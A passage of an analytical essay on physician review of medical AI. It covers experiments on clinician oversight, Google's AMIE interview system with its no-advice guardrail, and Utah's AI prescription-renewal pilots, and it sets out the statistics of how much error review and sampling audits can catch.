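Abulibdeh and colleagues make a more political argument in *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026). They call review by clinicians "symbolic reassurance" and give three reasons it fails: AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, a single supposedly neutral reviewer tends to miss harm to particular groups, and working conditions leave clinicians unable to question the software properly. They want communities to be able to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy the software to carry more of the liability. Jabbour's experiment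 gives some support to their second reason. The clinicians could see a biased model's mistakes only one patient at a time, and their accuracy fell even when an explanation showed the bias.

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price reaches a similar conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). He accepts that regulators and hospitals each have a role in governing medical AI but objects to how much they leave to the individual clinician. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he advises policymakers to reduce the clinician's role.

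Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen would rather improve review than rely on it less. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they write in *npj Digital Medicine* that for a clinician's judgement to protect patients, the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. They hold the organisation responsible for providing these from the system's purchase until its retirement.

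The conditions are sensible, and a hospital could use them to identify review that provides little protection, such as review by a radiologist with 20 seconds per image or a nurse who can't stop a pump. But the experiments suggest that reviewers would still miss many errors even if all four conditions were met. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had training, over 12 minutes a case and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT. It also misled Dratsch's radiologists, who could enter any category they liked. A fifth condition seems necessary, that reviewers have evidence about the individual case that does not come from the software, such as the dose that each intensive care physician had already chosen.

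In the August 2026 JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence, but the meta-analysis of 106 experiments does support their main point. In the Axios article *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' preferences matter, but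 they do not show that a physician's review makes treatment safer.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes a better reply by pointing out that most of the studies behind the essay measure steps in care, such as choosing a test or naming a diagnosis, and that many use simulated patients. Better steps do not always lead to better health. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model that advised clinicians improved how they recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial did not test AI working alone, so it doesn't refute Emanuel's group, but it shows why a high score on vignettes is weak evidence for removing the physician.

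### What a reviewer can add

The strongest argument for review is that a reviewer can have information that the software lacks. Most of these experiments remove that advantage by giving both the same written case or image. In a clinic, a physician can examine the patient again, ask a relative about a drug that is missing from the record or notice that a scan belongs to someone else. In Agarwal's experiment, information about the patient's circumstances made radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so. Emanuel's group also concedes in its essay that physicians matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies, including in cases with atypical features.

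Review also works best against the most serious errors, if the intensive care results are a guide. The unsafe doses there were extreme, and physicians stopped five out of six. Without review, all of them would have reached the patient. Even Dratsch's least experienced radiologists corrected one wrong rating in five. The case for review is therefore good when one missed error can kill, an unnecessary override does little harm, or a hospital does not yet know how often new software fails on its patients. The case is much weaker when someone routinely approves an accurate tool's recommendations using only the information the tool had.

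A simple dose limit would catch some extreme errors without a physician. But one of the unsafe recommendations was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose infected heart valves were leaking. Someone would have to anticipate every such combination to set limits for them all, while a physician at the bedside only has to know the patient.

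## An AI that interviews patients and a physician who approves the plan

In a design that Google published in July 2025, an AI interviews the patient, and the physician knows the case only from the AI's record. A physician at the bedside, by contrast, can find out things that the software's data do not include. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted Google's research chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to take a patient's history by text without giving individual medical advice. AMIE then drafts a diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care physician edits and approves before the patient sees them. The physician can do this hours later, so she does not have to be free when the patient is. This is prior review, and Vedadi and colleagues place it at the lowest autonomous level of the AMA's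 taxonomy.

### How the software withholds advice

The system has three agents, each a copy of the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash with different instructions. The dialogue agent asks about the complaint and the patient's medical history, and updates a summary before each reply. Once it can list possible diagnoses, it asks questions meant to tell them apart. At the end it presents its summary to the patient, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

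A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for a diagnosis of the patient's condition or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a drug, test, referral or change of diet. If it finds either, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts to limit the patient's wait. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may offer one. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

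The guardrail agent works from a written definition of advice and 11 labelled examples. To test it, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations. They agreed on 80% of the turns, so even people sometimes disagree about what counts as advice. The final labels came from the two students who agreed most, and the agent's classifications matched those labels on 96% of turns. Conversations have about 13 turns, so if errors are independent, the agent would misjudge at least one turn in roughly two out of five conversations. Some of those errors would only lead it to rewrite a harmless reply.

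The last agent writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which has four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (possible diagnoses, with reasons) and Plan. The agent records the facts before it proposes a diagnosis, and finishes by drafting a message to the patient in plain language.

### The physician's screen

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen that the reviewing physician uses. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript. She then sends the message or, if she doesn't have enough information, requests a follow-up consultation.

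Physicians who used the screen wanted more than its two options, such as calling the patient, ordering tests or sending someone straight to emergency care. The lack of an emergency option is serious because the definition of advice, read literally, covers telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A clinic that used this design would need a rule for handling emergencies without waiting for approval.

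### Sixty scenarios with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design on 60 written scenarios. Actors played each patient three times: once with AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without being told who had conducted the interview, although they may have recognized AMIE's notes, which were much longer. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

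| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Scenario's diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

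AMIE's possible breaches were minor. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. By contrast, a physician told a pregnant patient who took epilepsy medication that blood tests were on the way, before any reviewer had agreed. But only one evaluator judged each interview, and the clinicians had no training in a way of working that most physicians would find unnatural. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good these clinicians are in their own practice.

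The reviewers approved AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, but the evaluators considered their decision appropriate in only 30. In 26 cases, the evaluators thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly. They rated an even smaller share of the decisions on the two human groups' drafts as appropriate, 28% and 40%.

Reviewers' edits improved the diagnostic quality of AMIE's drafts in four cases and reduced it in 13. They improved 12 of the early-career physicians' drafts and 10 of the other clinicians'. The formula for errors after review predicts this pattern. Vedadi and colleagues note that part of the difference may also be regression to the mean, because the best drafts had the most room to get worse. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, and evaluators may have valued those reasons.

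The edits had benefits too. They improved the recommendations for follow-up, and the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or misremembered.

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. The saving could be smaller compared with an ordinary visit, where people talk instead of typing. The reviewers also found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once.

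### AMIE with real patients in Boston

Actors playing patients follow a script with a known diagnosis and have no reason to fear it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) showed how real patients differ, using a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Of the 114 patients who started, two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint listed for their appointment. Roughly 7% could not finish because of device problems, and older patients often needed a long time because they typed slowly or took many medicines. Patients rated AMIE's empathy lower than did the physicians who read the transcripts. Fewer than half of patients felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Patients with such doubts may not mention heavy drinking.

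The study did not test delayed approval. This version of AMIE was allowed to give advice and told patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched each chat live on a shared screen, ready to stop it, and spoke with the patient afterwards. Up to five days later, the patient saw another clinician, who received the transcript.

None of the 100 completed chats met the criteria for a safety stop. With so few chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible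 cancer, which made the patient anxious. Under the ban on advice, a physician could have removed or explained that diagnosis before the patient saw it.

AMIE listed the final diagnosis first in 56% of the 98 cases analysed and among its top three in 75%. These figures are lower than those from the scripted scenarios, but the correct answer was also less certain, since no diagnostic test ever confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases. Evaluators who did not know the source of each plan found AMIE's as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. In addition to reading AMIE's transcript, the clinicians could read the medical record and examine the patient. A physician who approves a plan remotely would lack at least the physical examination.

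Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger study with the American healthcare provider Included Health that compares AI with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the study as ongoing in August 2026.

### The question that nobody asked

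Suppose a woman has a burning pain in her stomach after meals, and the AI asks about food, medicines and nausea but never about black stools, a sign of bleeding. Its note describes an ordinary case of indigestion or an ulcer. Every sentence in the note is true, and the plan follows from it. A physician in the room might notice that the patient is pale and ask about black stools, but nothing in the note would prompt a remote reviewer to ask.

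In the actor study, researchers could count such omissions because examiners had listed ten important "red flag" questions for each scenario. AMIE covered 64% of them on average, so it left out three to four per interview. The human groups covered 40% and 52%, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician would not ask all ten. The omissions still matter for the reviewer, who approved nearly all of the messages. In a clinic, no one has such a list because the diagnosis is not yet known.

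A question the AI failed to ask is harder to detect than a mistake in the note. In one scenario, AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. If the patient mentioned the pain in the chat, a reviewer could catch the error by comparing the note with the transcript, but the transcript has no answer to a question the AI never asked. The note marks empty sections as "N/A", so a reviewer can see, for example, that the AI recorded nothing about allergies, but not that it skipped one question in a section that is otherwise full.

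The omissions also probably depend on which diagnoses AMIE is already considering, because it chooses many of its questions to distinguish between them. If the right diagnosis is not among them, AMIE may never ask the questions that would reveal it, and the transcript will read like a thorough interview about the wrong disease. Brodeur and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they examined AMIE's reasoning during the Boston chats. Its confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not it was right. In the conversations that ended without the correct diagnosis, further questions did not bring AMIE closer to it. A reviewer therefore can't rely on AMIE's confidence to identify which records to distrust, and automation bias may make her less inclined to look for gaps.

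Asking the patient to confirm the summary doesn't solve the problem either. A patient can correct a wrong date or add a forgotten medicine, but the woman with stomach pain may not know that the colour of her stools matters.

### What it costs to look beyond the record

Developers have tried several ways to give the physician more than the AI's summary. Vedadi and colleagues describe two other services: Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, and K Health, whose chatbot interviews patients before a clinician talks to them.

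| Design | What the physician can find | Physician's time |
|---|---|---|
| Note and full transcript (AMIE with the ban on advice) | Errors in the note, and missing questions if she thinks of them | About 60% of a text consultation |
| Rating every reply during the chat (Mo) | A missing question while the patient is still there to answer | A rating within 15 minutes of each reply, then a full read and a written summary |
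| Watching live and talking to the patient afterwards (Boston) | The same, plus answers to her own questions | The whole chat and the conversation after it |
| Consultation after the AI's interview (K Health, Boston) | Whatever she asks about and, in person, whatever an examination reveals | A consultation |

The transcript is the easiest of these safeguards to provide, and all ten physicians who helped design AMIE's screen wanted it. It can work when someone reads it for gaps. The Boston evaluators, whose task was to judge the interviews, found the family history inadequate in four of the 98 transcripts and the past medical history inadequate in two. But a busy clinician may not read it. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, Boston clinicians said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or the summary before the visit, partly because research staff had to email the documents.

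Contact with the patient is more reliable, because the physician can ask questions that the AI did not ask. One of the Boston supervisors ruled out an emergency this way. But such interventions were rare. The preprint reports three occasions on which a supervisor clarified or corrected something, and Hits Radio reports one hallucination and five chats in which someone added clinical information. Even by the higher count, a physician watched about 16 chats for each correction. This much supervision may be sensible when a hospital first tries a system, but it cannot relieve a shortage of physicians.

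Calling back only selected patients takes much less physician time than calling everyone. If a full text consultation takes one unit of time, reviewing an AMIE case takes about 0.6. In the actor study, reviewers declined to send 6.7% of the messages. If each of those patients then had a full consultation, the average would rise to 0.67 units, which saves a third of the physician's time. The saving would disappear only if 40% of patients needed a consultation. Calling every patient for a quarter of the length of a consultation would bring the average to 0.85 units. With selective calls, however, the reviewer has to suspect a gap before she calls, and the most dangerous records may be the ones that look complete.

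Independent questions could help with those records without taking much of physicians' time. A clinic could write a fixed list for each common complaint and have the software ask every question on it, regardless of the AI's working diagnosis. The reviewer would then see an answer about black stools for every patient with stomach pain. The lists would have to be longer than the examiners' ten questions, which were written for a known diagnosis, so patients would spend more time typing. The questions would also miss anything a patient cannot put into words. Google has since extended AMIE to live video, and Palepu (2026) writes that it can interpret visual and auditory cues and guide a physical examination, so far in simulated consultations. A reviewer who received the recording could see that a patient looked pale, but she would need time to watch it.

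## Utah prescriptions, from approval of every case to checks on a sample

In a pilot that began in January 2026, patients in Utah can ask an AI made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. At first, physicians approve every renewal. Later they will review renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy, and eventually only a sample of those. In the AMIE design, by contrast, a physician approves every message for as long as the system runs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI legally takes part in decisions about renewals.

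Renewals are a fairly low-risk place to start, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. They also make up about 80% of medication activity, by the state's count. A patient who can't get a renewal in time may go without a drug they need.

### How the AI handles a request

The rules are in a contract between Doctronic and two state bodies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

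The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the image and checks that the name matches. It also queries Surescripts, a US network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

The AI then takes a history by chat. It asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, new symptoms, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It defers to a physician licensed in Utah when information conflicts, the case is complex or the drug may be causing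 complications. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that patients whose requests the AI does not approve can have a free video visit.

The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, and the company also left out injectables. The list includes metformin, which is unsafe if the kidneys fail, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test, so the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) is only loosely correct in stating that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

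Such drugs matter because the AI has only the patient's answers and pharmacy dispensing records. According to the memorandum, a full health record might also contain recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings, a diagnosis the patient does not mention, or a hospital discharge summary showing that a doctor had stopped the drug. After a doctor stops a drug, the old prescription can still look active in the dispensing record.

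The office considered requiring patients to share their health records or attend a telehealth appointment before renewal. It decided against this partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free appointment, and that the company record why any patients decline. According to the memorandum, pharmacists, telehealth companies and covering doctors in busy clinics often renew prescriptions with no more information than the AI has, though past records are most useful for chronic disease, which is the pilot's whole subject.

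### What the state waived

The Utah office can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, as its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. For Doctronic, the licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a renewal. (The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).)

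The waiver also protects any physician who is named as the prescriber but has no contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, a Doctronic prescription may carry a physician's name even though no physician has looked at it.

Patients keep their right to sue. However, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet settled who is liable in such cases. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

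### The three phases

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision | After it takes effect |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | After it takes effect |

Phase three also includes a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI escalated and a yearly review of outcomes.

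Press accounts differ from the agreement's schedule in two places. Medical Economics reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement sets phase one at 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians would check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement has them review every decision for 1,000 patients. The first difference is large because the agreement sorts its drugs into nine groups. If those were the classes, the Medical Economics figure would mean 2,250 reviewed decisions. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, phase one averages 1.3 patients per drug, so some drugs may reach phase two before a physician has reviewed any renewals for them.

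The agreement names the measures Doctronic must report before it moves on, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no figure the AI has to reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires only "consistent safety" in phase one. This leaves the office free to respond to what it finds, but nobody can say in advance what result would keep the pilot in phase one.

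In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase one, the latest phase on record. Doctronic's AI has therefore been drafting renewals for physicians to approve and has not yet prescribed on its own. The agreement lasts 12 months from its signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more, so the pilot needed an extension to continue beyond October 2026.

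### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The figures below are its percentages converted to counts per 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What physicians concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
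| Escalated to a physician (280) | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted something more, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. The state counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, and by that measure 97% were appropriate.

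That figure is somewhat generous, because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, and a second physician might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted. The state attributes the first physicians' objections largely to ordinary disagreement between doctors, and it adds in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But if objections were random, second physicians would have objected to about 9% of the disputed cases, the same rate at which first physicians objected to all the renewals they reviewed. They objected to about a third, so some of the disputed renewals probably did lack information that a careful doctor would want.

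If the second physicians were right, the first ones held up two acceptable renewals for each doubtful one. That is a modest drawback in phase one, where a wrongly stopped renewal is usually delayed while someone finds a test result.

There are better reasons to be careful with the 91% and the 97%. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, the sample was small, and the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If that information left out a discharge summary, the physician could not take it into account, a limitation that also applies to reviewing AMIE's notes. The physicians were also reviewing recommendations that the AI had already made, which is the situation in which automation bias arises. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would reveal more if its reviewers could compare the history the AI collected with the patient's full record.

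In response to the 87 overcautious escalations, Adam Oskowitz, a physician and a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the AI approved all 87, its renewal rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. The added renewals would be the ones the AI had found doubtful, and the results of phase one would no longer describe the software in use. Under the agreement, Doctronic is expected to keep improving the AI, but the count of 250 patients doesn't have to restart after a change. The state's office says it is in no hurry for the AI to become less cautious.

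### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects and interactions, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the agreement only after the service went live. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Inquirer that the state had in effect said "you don't have a say in it".

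The state refused the next day. It said that the pilot met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board to look at the results as they came in.

The first of these reasons holds only for phase one, and the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without that review. The board objects mainly to what comes after phase one. It also describes an ordinary refill at its best. The office wrote in its memorandum that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, though it added that precise data are scarce. A patient who answers the AI's questions about side effects may get a closer check than one whose request sits in such a queue. The pilot could test this directly if its reviewers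 also assessed ordinary clinic renewals, without knowing which renewals came from the AI and which from a clinic.

The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that AI should complement physicians' judgement, not replace it. Since the dispute, the state has formed a joint working group with the board and listed physicians among the members of a new advisory group. It has also removed one drug from the list, presumably flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that the memorandum had singled out.

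About three months after the launch, the office's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but that share includes patients who cannot afford the drug, and a faster renewal would not help them.

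### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Nolla Health's pilot goes a step beyond renewals because its AI issues first prescriptions. Adults photograph their face and answer questions, and the AI chooses among treatment pathways that physicians approved beforehand. The pilot covers topical treatments such as creams, and excludes oral drugs and severe acne.

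According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the day's prescriptions afterwards. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's, because it has to recognise acne in a photograph, while a renewal starts from a clinician's diagnosis. Yet fewer than half as many of Nolla's cases get prior review. The difference is defensible because the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong blood thinner, and Nolla's fixed pathways rule out unusual prescriptions. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but this figure has the same weakness as Doctronic's, and agreement on a treatment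 does not prove that the diagnosis was right.

The state also seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. Nolla consulted the medical board before its launch. The office's contract with Nolla's parent company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors and forbids terms of service that limit liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

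Other Utah pilots reduce the clinician's role at different points in care. Legion Health's AI renews some psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce says that the AI must hand the patient over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, and that physicians check its first 250 requests. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans, though neither had started by early October. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a dental pilot that tests whether hygienists using an AI that reads X-rays can make certain diagnoses without a dentist. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test more tools, and the state has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about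 40 other proposals.

### How much a clean record proves

Each of these pilots relaxes its checks after a set number of cases. Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the AI makes a serious error at a true rate p, and errors are independent, the chance of 250 clean cases in a row is

(1 − p)^250

At p = 1.2%, this chance is about 5%. The clean record therefore makes a rate above 1.2% unlikely but is compatible with any rate below that. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. At 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 serious errors.

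| Clean cases | Matching stage | Highest rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, first stage | 3.0% |
| 250 | Doctronic, phase one | 1.2% |
| 600 | Nolla, first two stages | 0.5% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, phases one and two | 0.24% |

The table counts one prescription per patient. Counting every prescription would add cases, but errors in one person's prescriptions are likely to be correlated, so the bounds would improve less than if the added cases were independent.

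The bounds apply to the overall mix of drugs that patients happened to request. If 10 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner and all 10 renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. This is a good reason to count each drug class separately, as Medical Economics thought the pilot did.

A clean record has to mean that physicians found no serious errors. The absence of reported harm is weaker evidence because it reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physician, who in phase one can stop a dangerous renewal before the patient takes anything. In phase two, physicians can no longer step in beforehand. The relevant count is therefore all of the AI's serious errors, including those physicians stopped and those they would have missed.

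### What a sample finds

Suppose the AI reaches phase three and 0.5% of its renewals are wrong. If physicians review a random sample of n renewals and recognise every error they see, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.995^n. The last column of the table assumes a reviewer who recognises only 60% of errors, like the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier examples.

| Renewals reviewed out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one error | If the reviewer recognises 60% |
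|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 22% | 14% |
| 100 (10%) | 39% | 26% |
| 1,000 (all, as in phase two) | 99% | 95% |

With a 5% sample, reviewers would find no errors in nearly four months out of five, even though about five patients a month had received a wrong renewal. As with the sample of unread mammograms, they would probably miss a doubling of the error rate, because about 60% of months would still show no errors, but they would probably notice a large failure. If one renewal in ten were wrong, a month's 50 reviews would include at least one error more than 99% of the time.

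The agreement sets the sample as a percentage of renewals, but the chance of finding errors depends on how many renewals physicians review. If 0.5% of renewals contain an error, physicians need to review about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is 60% of a month's renewals for a service with 1,000, and 3% for one with 20,000. A fixed share of 5–10% is therefore least likely to catch errors when the service is small and new. The office could instead require a minimum number of reviews each month and let the percentage fall as the service grows.

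At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample covers 600 in a year and has a 95% chance of including at least one error. On average, it would find three of the year's 60 errors. The state can therefore use sampling to estimate roughly how often the AI is wrong, but sampling protects very few of the patients affected. Phase three can be safe only if the AI's error rate is acceptable without the review.

Phase three is attractive because it saves physicians time. At the two minutes a case assumed in earlier examples, physicians in phase one spend about 33 hours reviewing 1,000 requests. Phase two takes just as long because they still review every request, and its only gain is that patients don't wait. In phase three they would spend about nine hours on the 280 escalated requests and one to two and a half hours on the sample. Doubling the sample from 5% to 10% adds just over an hour.

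### Choosing which renewals to check

Reviewers can find more errors in the same time if they look where errors are likely or dangerous. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 renewals are for higher-risk drugs and contain three of the five errors. Reviewers would find all three by checking those 100, but only 0.5 errors on average by checking a random 100. If the long-run error rate for higher-risk renewals is 3%, checking 100 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 39% for a random sample of 100 from all renewals.

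The office's memorandum already singles out some drugs for extra precautions. It proposes that Doctronic ask every patient on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel about signs of bleeding, other interacting medicines and planned procedures, and send the case to a physician if any answer is yes. The first fill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can upset the body's salts, it proposes requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. These deferral rules apply before or soon after the patient gets the drug, earlier than an audit could. But the same drugs would also be sensible to oversample.

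Another obvious group to check is patients who decline to share their health record, because the AI has the least information about them. Under the office's recommendation, Doctronic would have a list of these patients. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation. Its alerts could help pick cases to check, but they should not be the only way of choosing them, because a second language model may miss the same things as the first.

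Any targeted sample depends on where someone expects errors to be. If physicians review only blood thinners, an error in how the AI handles asthma inhalers can go unnoticed indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to split the 100 reviews into 80 higher-risk renewals and 20 chosen at random from the rest. Reviewers would find 2.4 errors a month among the 80. Among the 20, they would rarely find an error in any one month and would have only about a 41% chance of finding one over a year, but they would detect a large fault in the low-risk group. If they know what share of each group they checked, they can weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

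Harm reports are a limited check on renewals outside the sample. Doctronic must tell the state about any harm it learns of, but a patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal goes to a hospital, which may not know that an AI was involved. The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that informing primary care doctors is up to patients, though the renewal appears in Surescripts for any doctor who looks.

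### Whether a wrong prescription can be recalled

Once the AI has sent a prescription, the pharmacist is the last person who can stop it before the patient takes a dose. The agreement requires a label showing that the renewal came from an AI, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. Pharmacists can spot an interaction with another drug they have dispensed, but they are unlikely to know about a kidney test from last week.

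A physician who finds an error after the drug is dispensed has to reach the patient and persuade them to stop taking it. How much this helps depends on the drug. If blood pressure tablets are slowly harming a patient's kidneys, the patient was already taking them before the renewal, so a call the next day prevents nearly all of the harm the renewal would have added. But if a hospital stopped a patient's blood thinner after a bleed and it is renewed by mistake, the first few tablets could be dangerous, and a call the next day may be too late.

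Monthly sampling finds errors more slowly. If physicians review each month's renewals at the end of the month, an error is 15 days old on average when they find it. By then the patient has used half of a 30-day supply or a sixth of a 90-day one. Patients outside the sample are worse off, because they may take their whole supply before anyone asks them another question. Limiting supplies to 30 days instead of 90 reduces their exposure by two-thirds and makes the AI repeat its questions sooner, although it may make the same mistake again. The limit also means that patients need 12 renewals a year instead of four.

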